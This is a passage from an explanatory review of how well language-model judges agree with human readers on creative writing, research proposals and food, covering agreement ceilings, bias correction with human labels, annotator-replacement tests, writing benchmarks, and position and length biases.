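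The two figures have very different ceilings. Each pair had about 58 readers. If 67% of the population prefer one argument, a majority of 58 readers will almost always prefer it too, so a perfect judge could score close to 100% against the majority. It could score only 67% against one reader and 75% against a majority of three.

A fair comparison measures the judge and a reader against the same target, either the majority of readers or a single random reader. The average reader sided with the majority 65.2% of the time, while the judge went against it 28.0% of the time. The judge's agreement with a random reader can be worked out from another figure in the paper. In 84.1% of cases, the judge's choice fitted the other readers' choices at least as well as a held-out reader's choice did. In the remaining 15.9%, the held-out reader sided with the majority and the judge went against it. Subtracting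 that 15.9% from 65.2% leaves 49.3% of cases in which both sided with the majority, and subtracting it from 28.0% leaves 12.1% in which both went against it. The judge and a random reader therefore agreed about 61% of the time.

| Target | Another reader | GPT-5-mini | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random reader | 56% | about 61% | 65–67% |
| Majority of about 58 readers | 65% | 72% | close to 100% |

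GPT-5-mini probably predicted these readers' choices somewhat better than one of the readers would have, though with only 50 pairs the 72% has a margin of error of 12 points either way. It still fell well short of predicting the majority perfectly. The 84.1% overstates how well it did, because that measure counts every case where the judge and the reader made the same choice as a success for the judge. Flipping a coin would score about 67% on it.

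The judge and the readers also seem to have found different pairs difficult. The researchers had sorted the pairs by the gap between the judge's earlier scores for the two arguments. Readers agreed with one another 58% of the time when the gap was small, 52% when it was medium and 58% when it was large, so pairs with a clear winner in the judge's scores were no clearer to readers.

Huang and colleagues report that five judges of emotional support agreed with one another at about 0.84. They describe this as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling", which they put at about 0.45. But models with similar training can share a taste that people lack, so agreement among the judges can't show that they have reached a ceiling on agreement with people. The paper compares the judges with people on 64 real support conversations that the participants had rated themselves, and finds a ρ of about 0.40,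 or a τ of 0.15. It concedes that this result alone can't establish that its judges measure what people care about.

Morabito and colleagues ran a more direct check on GPT-5, which scored the work in their experiment on users' expectations. Three people rated 54 submissions for each task. The researchers averaged over tasks and found that the judge's correlation with people (0.301) was almost the same as people's correlation with one another (0.298). Again, though, the judge's figure is a correlation with the mean of three raters, and the human figure is a correlation between two individuals. The formula above can put them on the same footing, since one more human rater should correlate with the mean at about √*r* × √*R*₃. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

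| Task | Two raters | Expected for a fourth rater, against the mean | GPT-5, against the mean | Ceiling, against the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Persuasive job message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

GPT-5 did better than a fourth rater probably would have on the image task, which had a target picture to compare against. It did about half as well on the two writing tasks. Each task had only 54 submissions, so the margins of error are wide (about 0.27 either way) and the shortfall on either writing task could be partly luck. Still, the paper's overall average hides this difference between the tasks, which matters to anyone judging jokes or persuasion.

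*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found much the same pattern with five judges and three human raters. The judges exceeded the human level on task quality when the paper compared them with the mean of the three people but compared the people with each other. With matched comparisons, the judges reached 88% of the human level on task quality, and 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics.

Even when the comparisons are matched, a judge sometimes agrees with people at least as well as another person would. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while two experts correlated at 0.158. By the same formula, another expert would correlate with that mean at about 0.34, well below the judge. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge's kappa with each of the four annotators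 was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range of the annotators' kappas with one another and above their average.

A judge can do better than a typical rater, perhaps because it is less erratic, but that is much easier than reaching the human ceiling. None of these results shows a judge reaching that ceiling on a matter of taste. An average can also hide where a judge fails. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reanalysed software-engineering benchmarks and split the items by how much raters agreed. On some benchmarks, the best judge's agreement with people fell to around zero on the items that divided raters most. In two of the datasets, those were only 4% to 12% of the items, so they barely affected the overall score, but such items may be much more common in fiction.

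### Ranking systems and judging single texts

Developers often use a judge to decide which of two writing systems is better overall, and a judge can get this right while being poor on individual texts. If people prefer system A's story in 70% of pairs, and a judge is right 65% of the time whichever system wrote the better story, it will pick A in 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 56% of pairs. Over 1,200 pairs, 56% is clearly above 50%, so the judge ranks the systems correctly but understates A's lead. Its verdict on a single pair is still wrong about one time in three, so an author whose story lost has much less reason to trust it.

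In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and human raters scored 300 samples of model behaviour on traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on single samples, and rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. A paper that reports only the correlation between averages gives little evidence of whether its judge can pick the better of two stories.

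Averaging removes random errors, but it preserves errors that consistently favour one side. If people prefer A in a share *w* of pairs, and the judge is right with probability *s*_A when A is better and *s*_B when B is better, the share of verdicts for A is

$$w\,s_A + (1-w)(1-s_B)$$

Suppose people prefer system A's output to system B's in 40% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 90% of the time when they prefer A but only 50% of the time when they prefer B. The judge favours A in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66% of pairs, so it ranks the systems in the wrong order. Its overall accuracy is also 66%. A second judge that is right 66% of the time in both directions would favour A in 47% of pairs and rank the systems correctly. Testing more pairs would narrow the margin of error around the first judge's result but wouldn't correct its ranking.

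*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan et al., 2025), the earlier version of the group's study of rating indeterminacy, measures the bias in a judge's estimates separately from its agreement with people. When two writing systems, A and B, are compared, the bias is the share of wins the judge gives A minus the share people give A.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

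A developer who knows the size of this bias can subtract it. Suppose the judge has compared the two systems on 1,200 pairs and favoured A in 66% of them. The developer then draws another 200 pairs at random from the same source and has both people and the judge label them. People prefer A in 41% of these pairs, and the judge prefers it in 65%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 24 points, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 24, or 42%.

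Prediction-powered inference is the general form of this correction. Write *f* = 1 when the judge picks A and 0 when it picks B, and *y* for the human choice in the same way. With *N* pairs that only the judge has labelled, and *n* that both have, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the judge's average over the large set, and the second is its average error on the small one. The same formula works for average scores. The estimate's sampling variance is Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*. A large unlabelled set makes the first part tiny, so most of the variance comes from how much the judge's errors vary on the labelled set.

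The correction removes the bias, but with a bad judge the corrected estimate may be no more precise than one from the human labels alone. In the example, the corrected 42% has a margin of about 8 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would have given 41% with a margin of about 7, so the developer would have done slightly better without the judge. Giving the judge less weight (multiplying *f* by about 0.37 in both terms) reduces the margin to a little over 6. A judge that was right on 95% of pairs in both directions would reduce the margin to about 4 with no reweighting.

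The method also has limits that more data won't remove. The labelled pairs must come from the same source as the rest, because a judge's bias on last year's stories may differ from its bias on this year's. The method corrects only the average, so it doesn't identify which of the 1,200 verdicts were wrong. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that prediction-powered inference treats each human rating as the correct answer, so if forcing readers to choose between two texts they find equally good distorts the ratings, the estimate will be distorted too.

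### When a model may replace a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to hire another rater or use a model. The researcher sets aside one human rater and checks, item by item, how well that person's labels and the model's each match those of the remaining raters. The model wins against that person if a statistical test shows that it matches the others at least as well, within a small margin that allows for its lower cost. The researcher repeats this for each rater, correcting for the number of tests, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

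Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets of text and images. They found that models could sometimes replace people, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open models of the time. The test needs the same group of raters to label every item, which rarely happens when readers come from a crowdsourcing site. Bamberger and colleagues had a similar problem. Each of their readers saw only ten pairs, too few to test every reader separately, so the paper reports the 84.1% figure instead of a pass or a fail.

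*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor co-written by all three inventors of the original test, removes the requirement by building panels from whatever ratings each item has. It draws a random sample of items, picks three human ratings for each and computes Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and computes alpha again. It repeats this procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a set margin below the human panel's in at least 95% of the repeats. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha). About 100 items are often enough for the test.

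With one standard prompt per model, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. On one dataset of persuasion judgements, no model passed. Human alpha there was 0.31, so the margin was about 0.07 and a mixed panel had to stay above roughly 0.24. Panels with the best models reached 0.18. The panel with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on 16 of the 20 datasets overall, reached only 0.06. Replacing one of three raters with random answers would leave an alpha of about 0.10, so Gemini's ratings seem to have reduced agreement more than random answers would. One possible reason is that the model scored consistently higher or lower than people did, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect rank correlation.

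On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, adding the same model to the panel raised its alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. People agreed with one another about equally well on the two datasets, so human disagreement alone can't explain why the model agreed with them so much better on one than on the other. This is only one persuasion dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using a model that judges chat answers well to judge arguments.

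The test seems to work in cases where its results can be checked against right answers. On a set of labelled photographs, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test becomes uninformative when people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was below that minimum for the readers of the plastics arguments (0.118) and for the general readers who judged the quality of prompted AI passages (0.08). It was well above the minimum for the MFA writers (0.41).

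A model that passes against the full pool of raters can still fail within a demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the full pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A model may also raise agreement by always siding with the majority, which is a problem if the aim is to predict how readers divide. For that case, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it makes the panel noticeably more consistent than people are.

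## How judges score on creative writing and other matters of taste

An early test of language models as judges of fiction found no positive correlation between any model's answers and those of experts. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) asked models of the time the same 14 yes-or-no questions that experts had answered about stories, some from *The New Yorker* and some written by AI.

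Larger tests followed in 2025, with results ranging from below 50% to above 80%. Most of the judges were models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are out of date, and current models may do better. The tests are still useful for working out which texts and which raters made judging hard.

### Stories ranked by upvotes

General-purpose models did best on LitBench, a set of 2,480 pairs of human-written Reddit stories. Because votes depend on exposure as well as quality, Fein and colleagues restricted which pairs they used. Every story had at least ten upvotes and was between 50 words and 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) long. The winner's lead had to be at least a quarter of its own total, so a story needed at least 14 upvotes to beat one with ten. The winner also had to be the later post, so it had collected more votes in less time.

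The researchers still had to control for length. In the pairs at this stage, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a judge could have reached 65% accuracy by always picking the longer story. They discarded pairs until winners were shorter than losers as often as they were longer.

To see whether the controls mattered, they trained small reward models on less carefully chosen pairs. One model, trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, levelled off at 65% on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length control, levelled off at 70% and usually scored the longer story higher. The same kind of model did better with only 43,827 fully controlled pairs. Some of that advantage comes from the test pairs following the same rules as the controlled training pairs. Still, the experiment shows how easily a model trained on votes can learn patterns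 that have little to do with writing.

Among zero-shot judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 73%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 all scored 70%. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 58% and 60%. The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders. They also tried six prompts on 500 training pairs and used the best one for each family of models.

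The best scalar reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 78% after training on the 43,827 pairs, and the best generative one did almost as well. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the scalar model's 5-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be chance. But part of that lead may come from having learned what r/WritingPrompts readers like, since the trained models had seen tens of thousands of earlier verdicts from the forum, while Claude had at most a short description of it. It's also hard to say how good 78% is without knowing how often two human readers agree, which vote totals don't show.

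Fein and colleagues then tested the best reward model on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowdworkers compared the top story with the bottom one. They preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. These pairs should have been easy to judge, since they had the widest score gap of any pair in the 64. Readers would presumably have split more evenly over two stories from the middle of the ranking.

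The 78% and 57% figures measure different things, so the drop between them may overstate how much skill the reward model lost. The first is the share of pairs on which the model picked the story with more votes, and the second is the share of individual choices it matched. If readers split 65 to 35 on every pair, a model that picked the majority's choice on three pairs out of four would match 57.5% of individual choices.

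Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the machine-written pairs. With 40 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so Claude may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

### When models wrote both texts

*Beyond Correctness* introduced a much larger test of this kind, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models each wrote five answers to prompts in 51 categories, which include fantasy stories, poems, product manuals, slogans and Chinese internet humour. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven raters experienced in judging creative work, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours, then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative and fit to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark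 if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text and the scores differed by a point or more. This produced 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 zero-shot judges averaged 53.9%. One generative reward model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict reached 81.8% in English. The researchers concluded that preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors and that judging taste may require written reasoning, but their tables support the first conclusion better than the second.

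| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

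The 81.8% is the best model's score in its better language. The six results for reasoning models average about 65%, still well above the scalar models' average.

AceMath was built to grade mathematics, so its poor results on fiction are unsurprising. Its English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in all eight genres, to the first decimal place. Two unrelated models wouldn't produce that by chance, so one set of numbers is probably a copying mistake. Leaving out AceMath and the doubtful Skywork-Gemma result raises the scalar models' average only from 52.7% to 54.9%. However, the researchers' statement that scalar models were indistinguishable from chance is wrong for RM-Mistral, which scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That score matched the larger of the two DeepSeek-based reasoning models.

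The two texts in each pair are also less similar in length than the researchers say. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because some preferred texts are extremely long (the standard deviation was 1,802 words for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones). A judge that tends to favor longer or shorter texts could gain or lose points for that reason alone.

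The raters' scores also cast doubt on whether the pairs are matched for correctness. Rejected texts averaged 1.6 in English and 1.1 in Chinese, and the scoring guide reserves a 1 for texts with significant problems, such as awkward wording, a rigid template or even the wrong language. The automatic filter should have caught the worst of these. If others got through, some pairs test more than taste, and the difficulty of judging taste is less of an excuse for the judges' low scores.

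The researchers also emphasize swings between genres, citing scores from 18.2% to 81.8%, but both of those scores come from Chinese poetry, where AceMath got the lower and Skywork-Gemma the higher. All but one of the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains 11 pairs, which would mean AceMath judged two correctly and Skywork-Gemma nine. Each score has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The same arithmetic gives 11 pairs of Chinese scripts and 23 of English ones, although the researchers state that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language.

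Some differences between genres are too large and consistent to be noise. The zero-shot judges' percentages imply 172 pairs of Chinese fiction and 118 of Chinese promotional writing. All 14 judges scored above 50% on the fiction, averaging 66%, and below 50% on the promotional writing, averaging 38%. Their overall Chinese average of 52% therefore combines fair agreement with the experts on fiction and consistent disagreement on promotional writing. In English, they did better on promotional writing (60%) than on fiction (53%). The raters may explain this reversal, since different people scored the two languages.

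Scores also varied a good deal between individual judges. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The Chinese score is significantly below chance for 600 pairs, so o3 tended to choose the pieces that the experts had not preferred.

### Averages that hide what a judge prefers

The Writing Quality benchmark from Chakrabarty and colleagues shows the same problem more clearly because it combines five sets of pairs from quite different sources. On average, GPT-4o scored 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and o1 51.7%, which the researchers describe as close to random. The newer o3 reached 64.3%, and the researchers' own best judge, trained mostly on professional writers' edits, reached 74.3%. These averages weight each set equally, whatever its size.

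| Set | Texts compared | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | AI and AI, or human and AI | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Human and human | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | AI and AI | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |

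On Synthetic Mirror, the human passage must have been the right answer every time, because Pangram, the AI-text detector, scored 100% by always picking the passage that looked less like AI. GPT-4o picked the AI passage in more than nine pairs out of ten, far more often than it would have by guessing. On LAMP, every zero-shot judge scored between 37% and 42%, so they all leaned towards the versions that experts liked less.

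Synthetic Mirror is a weak test of taste because a detector can solve it perfectly. Without that set, the trained judge's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. LAMP also favours the trained judge, because the judge's training pairs came from the same collection. On the three remaining sets, o3 averaged 71% and the trained judge 66%.

The improvement since *Art or Artifice?* looks real. On 144 pairs of stories from that study, GPT-4o scored 56% and o3 scored 85%. Some pairs set a human story against an AI one, which a detector can solve, but detection can't explain all of o3's success. Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored 72.6%. It was almost always right on the human–AI pairs and close to guessing on the rest, which implies that about 45% of the pairs were human–AI. Even if o3 got all of those right, it must have got about 73% of the AI–AI pairs right to reach 85%. But the AI stories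 came from models of unequal ability, so one story may have been clearly better in many of these pairs.

The benchmark also included Skywork-8B, a scalar reward model trained on general preference data, which makes it a fairly direct test of whether such training carries over to taste. Skywork scores 93% on a standard benchmark for reward models but scored only 60.5% here. Without Synthetic Mirror, its average drops to 53%, almost exactly what the related Skywork-Llama model scored on WritingPreferenceBench. On Style Mimic, where award-winning authors or their MFA imitators wrote every passage, Skywork scored 34%. General preference training seems to have done little to help it predict which prose experts prefer. Fein and colleagues got much better results with preference data about stories.

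### Why LitBench scores are higher

DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench but 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini fell from 70% to 57%. Since the same models scored lower on WritingPreferenceBench, stronger judges on LitBench don't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. WritingPreferenceBench's mixture of genres doesn't explain it either, because on English fiction alone DeepSeek-R1 scored 41% and o4-mini scored 56%.

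The tests differ both in who wrote the texts and in who rated them. DeepSeek-R1 has scores for all four combinations:

| Labels | People wrote both texts | Models wrote both texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 71% (LitBench) | 57% (LM Arena) |
| Experts | 47% (Style Mimic) | 49% (WritingPreferenceBench, English) |

For this model, either change alone removed most or all of the advantage. The sets also differ in length, genre and prompt, so the table can't isolate the cause, and this model may not be typical. On Style Mimic, o1 and o3 both scored around 68%. Memorization may have raised their scores, since some of the passages are published work by well-known authors.

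Machine-written pairs are probably harder to judge because the two pieces differ less. Amateur writers on Reddit vary widely in plot, humour and control, while assistant models tend to produce tidy, competent prose. Claude's drop to about chance in the LitBench follow-up fits this explanation, although the follow-up also used different raters.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, varied the writer while keeping the human raters and model judges the same. Five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. For overall creativity, the models' average rank correlation with the human raters was 0.34 on the human texts and 0.20 on the machine ones. For emotion, it fell from 0.20 to 0.09, but for originality it stayed at 0.40, so agreement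 depended on the writer for some qualities and not for others.

The judges' scores correlated least with people's ratings for attractiveness, at 0.07 for both kinds of text. People may have disagreed more about attractiveness, which would limit how high the correlation could be. Scored examples, a vote among three models and a debate between models didn't consistently improve the results. For originality, fluency and elaboration, simple measures such as variety of vocabulary matched people's ratings about as well as the best zero-shot judge did. The judges' moderate success on those qualities therefore doesn't require much literary understanding.

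The labels also reward different things. An upvote means a reader enjoyed a story enough to click. The raters for WritingPreferenceBench followed a guide that gives lower scores to competent but predictable writing, so a smooth, conventional story could do well on Reddit and lose under the guide. General readers in the experiment with MFA writers also cared more about flow and clarity than the writers did. If general-purpose judges favor the same qualities as general readers, they should agree with voters more than with experts. The LM Arena scores are a reason for caution, because the judges did poorly there even though the labels came from a crowd.

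The instructions to the judges may also explain some of the gap. Fein and colleagues chose from six prompts, three of which asked the judge to predict Reddit votes. The WritingPreferenceBench judges all got the same standard prompt about creativity, style and emotional effect, without the scoring guide's warnings about predictable writing. Giving them that guide would have tested more fairly whether they could apply the experts' standard.

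### Whether written reasoning helps

Results on the two benchmarks also seem to conflict on whether written reasoning helps. On LitBench, a generative reward model that output only a letter did about as well as the best scalar model, at close to 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%, or 74% at best with larger models. On WritingPreferenceBench, the reasoning reward models did better than the scalar ones.

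LitBench offers the cleaner comparison because it trained judges with and without reasoning on the same stories. WritingPreferenceBench didn't test any model both with and without reasoning. Its reasoning models also differ from its scalar ones in their underlying models and training, and any of these differences could have produced the higher scores. Two of the three reasoning models have 7 billion parameters, but one scored 57% in English and the other 82%, a difference that the use of reasoning can't explain because both models use it.

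Across the 14 zero-shot judges on WritingPreferenceBench, special training in reasoning was also barely correlated with accuracy (0.08). This doesn't show whether writing out reasons improves accuracy, because the researchers asked every judge to justify its choice.

How a judge learned to reason probably matters more. Fein and colleagues' judge learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the test as a zero-shot judge. It may have picked up GPT-4.1's mistakes too, since its own score of 72% is close. Training for the RM-R1 models also included reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, which favoured reasoning that led to the right answer.

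Zero-shot judges on LitBench were about 15 points more likely to be right when their explanations discussed plot. Most other features of the explanations, such as whether they mentioned particular elements of craft, made little difference. The plot result may reflect the stories more than the judges, because when one plot clearly works better, the pair is easier to decide and the judge has more reason to mention plot.

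Training on explanations can also help judges that give only a verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 edited paragraphs. The versions that compared paragraphs scored 58–61% on the Writing Quality benchmark. Adding explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, modelled on examples by professional writers, raised their scores to 67–70%. Judges that only read the explanations during training and then gave bare verdicts did slightly better than those that learned to write explanations themselves.

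With only 1,000 paragraphs to train on, a model may get information from explanations that it couldn't learn from the labels. The LitBench judges had over 40 times as many examples, so explanations may have been less useful to them. Most of the improvement also came from sets that included human–AI pairs. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the *Art or Artifice?* pairs, but only from 36% to 43% on the human–human pairs, which is still below chance.

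On this evidence, a judge that gives only a verdict is the better starting point for a developer with plenty of labelled pairs. It costs less to run and was more accurate in the one direct comparison on stories. But these results cover accuracy on fixed pairs, and the ranking of judges can change once a developer uses them to train a model to write.

### Taste in research and food

Taste also matters in research, because researchers have to choose projects before knowing how they will turn out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of this taste for AI safety research, which tries to reduce the risks from advanced AI. They called it *TASTE*, but it is unrelated to the dataset of graphic designs with the same name. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers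 scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Based on their first scores, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion alone did not raise the overall rate, but agreement after discussion reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals.

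On these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Both figures measure agreement with the same labels, each from one confident researcher. The human figure is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew each proposal's score at random from one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who gave the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, people agreed 83% of the time.

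Fable 5's 60% may overstate its skill, because it was the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 coin-flippers would typically also score about 60% on a test of 92 pairs. Its score of 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions is stronger evidence of some skill. That leaves only about four correct choices among the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points.

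Fable 5 also did better when it had more time to reason, with 48% at the lowest setting and 60% at the highest. A version of the test that scored proposals one at a time showed a similar rise, from 46% to 58%. None of the other models in this comparison improved in both versions. Both versions use the same 92 pairs, so their results aren't independent.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on *TASTE*. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Still, these results don't support the idea that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models become more capable.

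It's less clear that the labels measure taste. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 21% of disagreements to differences in how much researchers valued importance, novelty and practicality. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% from one person misreading the proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for the first round of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

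*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models design experiments rather than how well they choose between proposals. Its human experts had much longer to prepare, each spending 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same computing budget and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt set the human standard.

Models can now predict which foods people prefer about as well as ordinary people can. *TasteBench* (2026) tested them on 935 pairs of plant-based foods, drawn from 215 products, where the task was to predict which of the two a tasting panel preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65.4% of the time, and the median panellist, who had no training in tasting, was right 65.0% of the time. The best model trained on the panel's own data scored 61.8%, so trained judges did not have the advantage they had on LitBench, perhaps because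 215 products are too few to learn from. Combining Gemini with a trained model raised accuracy to 68.3%.

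## Biases that separate judges from human readers

When a judge scores clearly below 50% on creative writing, as OpenAI's o3 did on Chinese pieces, something in the texts is swaying its choices, because random mistakes alone wouldn't push the score that low. Anyone who relies on a judge needs to know what it is.

A judge's preference for a feature such as length is a bias only to the extent that it differs from the readers' own. If subscribers to a magazine like longer stories, a judge that predicts their choices should favour longer stories too. The usual test changes one feature of a text, keeps the rest fixed and counts how often the judge's verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) did this with 500 pairs of chat answers for each bias. For every bias except length, it left out pairs whose lengths differed too much, since a judge might otherwise be reacting to length.

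### Display order

A judge that must choose between two texts may favour the one shown first or the one shown second, whatever the texts say. If the texts are close in quality, a slight bias of this kind can decide the verdict.

A judge may reverse its verdict after two texts swap places simply because of random noise. If a judge picks its favourite text with probability *p* each time it sees the pair, the chance that the two orders produce different winners is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks whichever text comes first with probability *q*, the chance of different winners is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this to interpret the reversals of four judges from 2024. Qwen 2.5 reversed on 42.1% of pairs, which could be noise. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8%, about the rate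 expected from a judge that picked the first text 88% of the time regardless of content.

Position bias varies just as much among newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between summaries. When the order was swapped, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its choice on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders in 795 cases, 794 of them favouring the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in only 106 cases, 68 of them favouring the second.

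*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But the judges were comparing two identical answers and could declare a tie, so the result is weak evidence of how order would affect their choice between two different stories of similar quality.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), the judge kept its verdict on quality in 83% of cases when the order of the two texts was swapped, but it matched a human reviewer's preference on 40% of 30 pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.078. The estimate of agreement is rough because each pair had one reviewer.

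When a judge's verdict reverses after the two texts are swapped, counting the pair as a tie cancels the preference for a position but also discards whatever the judge had picked up about the texts. Scoring one text at a time avoids the problem of which text comes first, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges and found that scores still depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores and on the order of the criteria.

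Position bias can be worse when a model ranks a whole list at once. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the first text last in 67% of lists of humorous texts and 37% of lists of persuasive ones. Each list had five texts, so the rate expected by chance is 20%.

### Length and formatting

Length bias starts in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, so a reward model can improve its accuracy by treating length as a sign of quality. The Reddit stories used to build LitBench had the same skew until Fein and colleagues removed it.

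Soumik measured length bias in finished judges by pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that deserved no better than a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. When the shorter version was a complete answer with the end cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

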